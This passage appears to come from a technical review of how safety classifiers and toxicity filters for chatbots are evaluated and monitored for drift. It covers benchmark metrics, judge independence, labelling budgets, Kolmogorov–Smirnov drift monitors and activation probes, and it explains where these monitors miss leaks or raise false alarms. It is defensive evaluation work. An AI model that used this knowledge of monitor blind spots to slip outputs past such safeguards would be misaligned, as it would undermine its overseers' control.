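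Overlap between training and test data makes some other results less informative. Pham and colleagues report that UniGuard still performs well on ordinary prompts and replies, but six of the eight results come from datasets that also supplied its training examples. On the other two, OpenAI's moderation set and SafeRLHF, F1 changed by less than one point, which is no sign of a loss. For proprietary models such as GPT-5.2, outsiders can't check whether the training data included the public benchmarks.

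A better design can sometimes replace varied training data, as it did for the Gemini probes. The researchers knew that averaging was diluting the signal, so they used rolling windows, which worked on long prompts without any long training examples. The causes of the errors with retrieved documents are less clear. She and colleagues tried only longer reasoning and new instructions, so their results don't show whether training guards on requests with documents attached would make the verdicts more stable.

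## Testing for shift before deployment and monitoring it afterwards

A classifier's performance on held-out comments is weak evidence of how it will handle chatbot replies, so a developer has to test it on such replies. The replies should come from the language model that will be deployed, with the same instructions and sampling settings, and should respond to prompts like those users will send.

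### Building the test

The number of prompts matters more than the number of replies, because replies to one prompt tend to be alike. With k replies per prompt and a correlation of ρ between the labels of two replies to the same prompt, the variance of an estimated error rate grows by a factor of

1 + (k − 1) · ρ.

For 200 prompts with five replies each and ρ = 0.3, the factor is 2.2, so the 1,000 labels give an estimate about as precise as 455 labels on replies to different prompts would.

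People should label the replies under the policy the filter will enforce, without seeing the classifier's scores. They also need to read the prompt. Welbl and colleagues asked annotators whether a continuation added to the toxicity already in the prompt, so a harmless continuation would not count as toxic just because the prompt was hostile.

Some of the test text should come from sources not used in training or tuning, such as a new website, topic or language model. A random split puts text from every source in both the training and test sets, so a classifier that has learned each source's quirks will score well on the test set. Holding out one dataset may not be enough if similar ones remain in the training data, as in the tests by Faulkner and colleagues.

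The developer should then report the false-negative and false-positive rates at the threshold the filter will use, both overall and for the worst group. Because some groups will look bad by chance, the developer should also label a fresh sample from the worst group to check whether the problem is real. For example, if 20 groups each have a true leakage of 1% and the developer labels 300 accepted replies per group, there is a more than 80% chance that at least one group will have a measured leakage of 2% or more.

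Testing has to cover the controlled output as well as the classifier. The developer can run the same prompts with and without the control and compare toxicity, relevance and the number of refusals. To measure over-blocking, the developer also needs a labelled sample of rejected replies.

### What the RealToxicityPrompts metrics measure

Most of the toxicity results for steering methods in the preceding sections come from one benchmark and its two metrics. To build it, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, took 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective API's score range. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt. A language model writes 25 continuations of each prompt, with up to 20 tokens each, and Perspective API scores them. The metrics are:

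- expected maximum toxicity, the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts
- toxicity probability, the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 scores is 0.5 or higher

For unmodified GPT-2 on non-toxic prompts, they are 0.51 and 0.48.

Both metrics depend on the worst of 25 continuations, whereas a chatbot user normally receives one reply. If every continuation has the same probability p of scoring at least 0.5, the toxicity probability is 1 − (1 − p)²⁵, so a value of 0.48 means that 2.6% of continuations are toxic. The value would also be 0.48 if 48% of prompts always led to toxic text and the rest never did, but then 48% of continuations would be toxic. *GLaM* (2021), which presents a language model of that name, notes that even one toxic suggestion in 100 is likely to be very problematic for applications. At that rate, the toxicity probability would be 0.22 if the risk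 were the same for all prompts.

The number of continuations drawn per prompt also has to be the same for every method. Gehman and colleagues reported that PPLM cut the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 0.48 to 0.17. Their table lists 25 continuations per prompt, but they write in their description of the experiment that they drew only ten for PPLM because it was so slow. If ten is correct, part of the improvement comes from drawing fewer continuations. If every prompt carried the same risk, unmodified GPT-2 would have scored 0.23 with ten continuations. The effect would be smaller if the risk were concentrated in certain prompts.

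Neither metric measures over-blocking. A model that answered every prompt with the same harmless sentence would get an excellent score. The prompts are also halves of sentences from the web, so they are better suited to testing autocompletion than conversation.

Short continuations cause further errors. Welbl and colleagues found that 20 tokens can give too little context to judge toxicity, and that cutting text off can shorten a harmless word to something that looks like a swear word. They recommend using longer samples and removing any unfinished sentence at the end. Automatic scores tended to agree more with human ratings on longer texts.

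There was early evidence that Perspective API, the benchmark's only toxicity scorer, was less reliable on machine-written text. Gehman and colleagues compared its scores with their own judgements of 100 web documents and 100 texts from GPT-2. Agreement was 88% for the web documents, with a correlation of 0.83, and 80% for GPT-2's texts, with a correlation of 0.65. With so few texts, the difference in agreement could be due to chance. The difference in correlation is less likely to be, but it could also arise if GPT-2's texts varied less in toxicity than the web documents.

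### Why the judge must be independent of the controller

If the same classifier filters the output and evaluates it at the same threshold, the measured leakage is zero however poor the classifier is, because it scored every toxic text that got through as harmless.

A different classifier trained on the same data can have a milder form of this problem, because it may learn the same spurious features. Suppose 5 of every 1,000 replies the filter accepts are toxic. A judge with 90% recall whose errors are unrelated to the filter's would find 4.5 of them on average. A judge that misses 80% of them would find only one, and the developer would estimate leakage at 0.1% instead of 0.5%.

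Even an independent judge can overstate leakage when toxic replies are this rare. If it also flags 3% of harmless replies, it adds about 30 false positives per 1,000, and measured leakage is 3.4%. The developer therefore needs human labels on a sample of the controlled output to estimate the judge's error rates and correct for them.

Welbl and colleagues used BERT for their filter to avoid using Perspective API for both filtering and evaluation. But both classifiers were trained on online comments, so they may have made some of the same mistakes.

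Changing the judge that scores the answers can change the conclusion of an evaluation. *DSCD* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a steering method that uses no external classifier. The method estimates next-token probabilities at different layers of the language model and lowers the probability of tokens favoured by layers it identifies as toxic. The paper compares it with DINM, which edits the model's weights, and with a combination of the two, using prompts designed to elicit harmful answers from Llama 2 7B. The table shows the percentage of answers that each judge classified as safe, averaged over five kinds of test.

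| Method | RoBERTa as judge | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 alone | 57.5 | 42.9 |
| DSCD | 65.9 | 45.7 |
| DINM | 95.2 | 61.3 |
| DINM and DSCD | 98.8 | 63.7 |

RoBERTa classified almost all of the combined method's answers as safe, but GPT-4o classified more than a third of them as unsafe. DSCD's own advantage over the unmodified model shrank from 8.4 percentage points with RoBERTa to 2.9 with GPT-4o. The published percentages suggest that GPT-4o judged only about 175 answers from the unmodified model and 245 from DSCD. If so, the 2.9-point difference could easily be due to chance.

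Dong and colleagues attribute the lower scores to RoBERTa's errors. They say it relies on words from its training data rather than the meaning of the answer, so it can label harmful content safe when it contains no toxic words. That is plausible, but they report no human labels for these answers, so the experiment shows that the judges disagree but not which one is right. Language-model judges also make mistakes, as GPT-5-mini did on HateBench's harmless samples.

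### How many labels a rare error requires

Once the chatbot is in use, the most direct way to monitor leakage is to label a random sample of accepted replies. If leakage is 0.5%, a sample of 1,000 will contain about five toxic replies. Finding five gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.16% to 1.16%, which is too wide to tell whether leakage is below 1%. Estimating a leakage of 0.5% to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 19,000 labels.

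Detecting a change is also slow. Suppose the developer labels 1,000 replies a month and investigates whenever ten or more are toxic. At a leakage of 0.5%, this rule causes a false alarm in about 3% of months. If leakage doubles to 1%, the chance of an alarm each month is only 54%.

Labelling more of the high-scoring texts and reweighting the results, as Welbl and colleagues did, works well for finding examples but may do little for a leakage estimate. Suppose a second classifier flags 2% of accepted replies, and these include 60% of the toxic ones. With an overall leakage of 0.5%, 15% of the flagged replies are toxic, but only 0.2% of the others are. The developer labels 500 replies from each group and computes

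leakage = 0.02 · (toxic share of flagged replies) + 0.98 · (toxic share of the others).

The sample will contain about 76 toxic replies instead of 5, which is useful for retraining, but the standard error of the leakage estimate only falls from 0.22 to 0.20 percentage points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged replies, where the developer expects to find just one toxic example. Putting about 860 of the labels on unflagged replies and 140 on flagged ones would lower the standard error to 0.16 points.

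### Monitoring the scores without labels

Because labels are slow and expensive, many monitors look for changes in the classifier's scores instead. A common one is a sliding-window version of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares recent scores with a fixed reference set. For every possible score x, let F_ref(x) be the share of reference scores at or below x and F_w(x) the same share for the latest w scores. The test statistic is the largest difference:

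D = max |F_w(x) − F_ref(x)|, taken over all x.

If 90% of reference scores are below 0.1 but only 65% of recent ones are, D is at least 0.25. Each new text replaces the oldest one in the window, and the program raises an alarm when D exceeds a threshold.

A monitor that makes a comparison after every text needs a higher threshold than a single test does. When two samples of 100 scores come from the same source, D exceeds 0.19 in about 5% of comparisons, so a monitor using that threshold would soon raise a false alarm. To set the threshold, Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, ran the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the highest D in each, and took the 97th percentile of these values, which was 0.29 in one setting.

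Leong tested the monitor with four classifiers, including Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts from a different collection, such as paraphrased harmful requests or requests in Singlish. Combining the five collections, four classifiers, two window sizes and 20 random repetitions gave 800 tests. A test succeeded if the alarm came after the change and a matching stream without a change produced no alarm.

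The success rate was 86.8%, and with a window of 100 the alarm came an average of 39.7 prompts after the change. All 800 tests eventually produced an alarm, and the 106 failures were premature alarms or alarms on the unchanged stream, so the success rate mainly reflects false alarms rather than missed shifts.

These figures do not measure how well the monitor detects a loss of accuracy. The new prompts were mostly harmful and the old ones were harmless, so even a perfect classifier's scores would have jumped. Leong acknowledges that the tests measure whether the monitor detects a constructed change in scores. In one of the five collections, the harmful requests were inside long harmless text, and the program kept only the first 1,000 characters of each prompt. The classifiers therefore received only harmless text for 200 of the 300 prompts, but the monitor still raised alarms.

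The shifts were also sudden and complete. In a simulation where only some of the prompts changed, a window of 100 prompts detected the shift at least 80% of the time only when the new kind made up 20% or more of the traffic. Methods that accumulate small deviations over time detected the shift when the new kind made up 4% of the traffic, after about 930 prompts. However, one of these methods, CUSUM, had a false-alarm rate close to 100% in one run of Leong's test on mixed harmless traffic and 6.6% in the other.

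Mixed traffic also raised the false-alarm rate of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, from 4.3% to 23.4% when harmless prompts came from five sources, including code and creative writing. Resetting the threshold on a representative sample lowered the rate to 2.6%. The 23.4% figure may be too low for real traffic, because Leong first removed every prompt that the classifier scored above 0.5. These included 62% of the creative-writing prompts, which were supposed to be harmless.

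Leong also tried to repair the classifier's decisions after an alarm, using conformal prediction. This method returns a set of possible labels that should contain the correct one at least 90% of the time, and the system abstains unless the set has exactly one label. To adapt the method to new text, the program weights each old labelled example by

p_new(x) / p_old(x),

which it estimates by training a classifier to tell old texts from new ones. It limits the weights to between 0.1 and 10.

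This reweighting failed for three of the four safety classifiers. The texts' internal representations had so many dimensions that the program could separate old from new perfectly, so it gave every old example the minimum weight of 0.1, which is the same as not reweighting at all. The usual warning sign is a low effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², but this was at its maximum because all the weights were equal.

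Leong tried compressing the representations to 32 dimensions on only one shift, where it raised the share of label sets that contained the correct label from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. But all the old examples were harmless and all the new ones harmful, so the experiment did not test covariate shift alone. The study is a single-author preprint, and its current version lists 19 corrections to the previous one. Other researchers would need to replicate the results before developers relied on the exact figures.

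### Estimating which verdicts are wrong

A monitor can track accuracy more closely by estimating whether each verdict is correct. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) does this with two probes on the safety classifier's internal activations. One probe checks texts classified as safe, where the only possible error is missing unsafe content, and the other checks texts classified as unsafe, where the only possible error is blocking safe content. The developer trains both probes on examples labelled under the desired policy. When a probe estimates that a verdict is more likely wrong than right, the program reverses it.

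The table shows results, in per cent, for three classifiers on two datasets. Recovered texts are unsafe texts that the classifier accepted and the probe then caught.

| Classifier and dataset | Missed unsafe texts recovered | Harmless texts blocked before | Harmless texts blocked after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, PKU-SafeRLHF | 70 | 4.9 | 8.0 |
| WildGuard, PKU-SafeRLHF | 38 | 12.0 | 6.7 |
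| Beaver, PKU-SafeRLHF | 81 | 1.8 | 8.8 |
| Llama Guard 3, WildGuardMix | 35 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| WildGuard, WildGuardMix | 29 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| Beaver, WildGuardMix | 55 | 0.5 | 2.8 |

The three highest recovery rates, from 55% to 81%, came with more over-blocking. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a probe with access to the activations recovered 70% of the unsafe texts that Llama Guard 3 missed, compared with 22% for a probe given only the classifier's score. The classifier confidently scores many of the missed texts as safe, so its score is little help in detecting them.

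GPT-5-Nano, a language model, supplied the labels used to train the probe and to score the results in the table. It agreed with the datasets' human labels on about 92% of texts in PKU-SafeRLHF and 93% in WildGuardMix. When Sandoval and Topcu scored the corrected verdicts against the human labels instead, agreement rose in four of the six cases and fell in two. WildGuard's agreement with the human labels on WildGuardMix fell from 98.7% to 95.7%. The starting figure is probably inflated because WildGuard had trained on some of those texts, but the probe had also learned to reproduce GPT-5-Nano's disagreements with the human labels.

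The same probes can monitor the system. If their probabilities are calibrated, the average chance of error they assign to accepted texts equals the leakage. Sandoval and Topcu's monitor counts the verdicts that the probes mark as doubtful and raises an alarm when the count stays above its normal level.

They tested this on Llama Guard 3 by adding texts from a harm category that the probes had not been trained on. The category's share of the traffic rose from zero to 30% over 19,000 texts. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, ten for each of ten categories, when the new category made up a median of 11.5% of the traffic. By then, about 420 texts of the new kind would have arrived. The monitor also raised false alarms on 14 of 90 unchanged streams. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the classifier's scores also detected all 100 changes, slightly later, at a median share of 13.4%, but raised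 no false alarms.

After an alarm, the developer labels 300 texts and retrains the probes, making up to four attempts. The program accepts a repair if, on a separate set of 300 labeled texts, recall is at most five percentage points below its level before the change and over-blocking is at most five points above its own. Of 100 episodes, 79 ended in an accepted repair.

However, recall rose after the repair in only 44 of the 79 episodes. It stayed the same in 27 and fell in 8, and the median change was 1.4 points. The old probes may already have been good enough in many episodes. The check is also imprecise. One set of 300 labelled texts included 47 unsafe ones, so the standard error of recall was about six points, more than the permitted fall of five. In that episode, the repaired system failed on the 300 texts but passed on a larger set of 2,820.

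Repeated repairs can make later changes harder to detect. After each accepted repair, the program adds the new category to the reference traffic. After four repairs in one sequence, these additions made up more than half of the reference traffic, and the next change caused no alarm. Sandoval and Topcu simulated all these changes by mixing one category at a time into recorded text, and they say that naturally occurring drift remains untested.

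### Shifts that unlabelled data cannot reveal

A monitor that uses no labels cannot detect a pure definition shift, because everything it measures, including scores, activations and estimated errors, comes from texts that have not changed.

Monitoring for change also can't detect an error that was there from the start. If the filter leaks 3% on its first day and the developer uses that day's traffic as the reference, a steady 3% looks normal.

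A monitor that uses no labels may detect that the texts have changed, but it cannot show whether the classifier still scores them correctly. Suppose a new slang phrase appears in 4% of replies and the classifier gives them all a low toxicity score. Those scores are right if the phrase is friendly, but if it is an insult, the filter is letting all of those replies through. The texts and scores are the same in both cases, so only someone who knows what the phrase means can decide whether the scores are right.

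Estimating errors with probes has the same limit. The average estimated error equals the true error rate only while the probes stay calibrated, and Sandoval and Topcu point out that drift can make them miscalibrated. For example, if a phrase changes meaning, a probe trained on the old meaning will make confident errors.

The developer should therefore respond to an alarm by labelling recent texts, and also needs to label some random texts when there is no alarm. A modest labelling programme can miss small changes, as the slow monitor of Priye and colleagues showed, but large changes take few labels to find. In the homework-service example, leakage rose from 0.54% to 3.7% when mild swearing became unacceptable. A random sample of 200 accepted replies would contain about seven violations under the new policy, compared with about one under the old.
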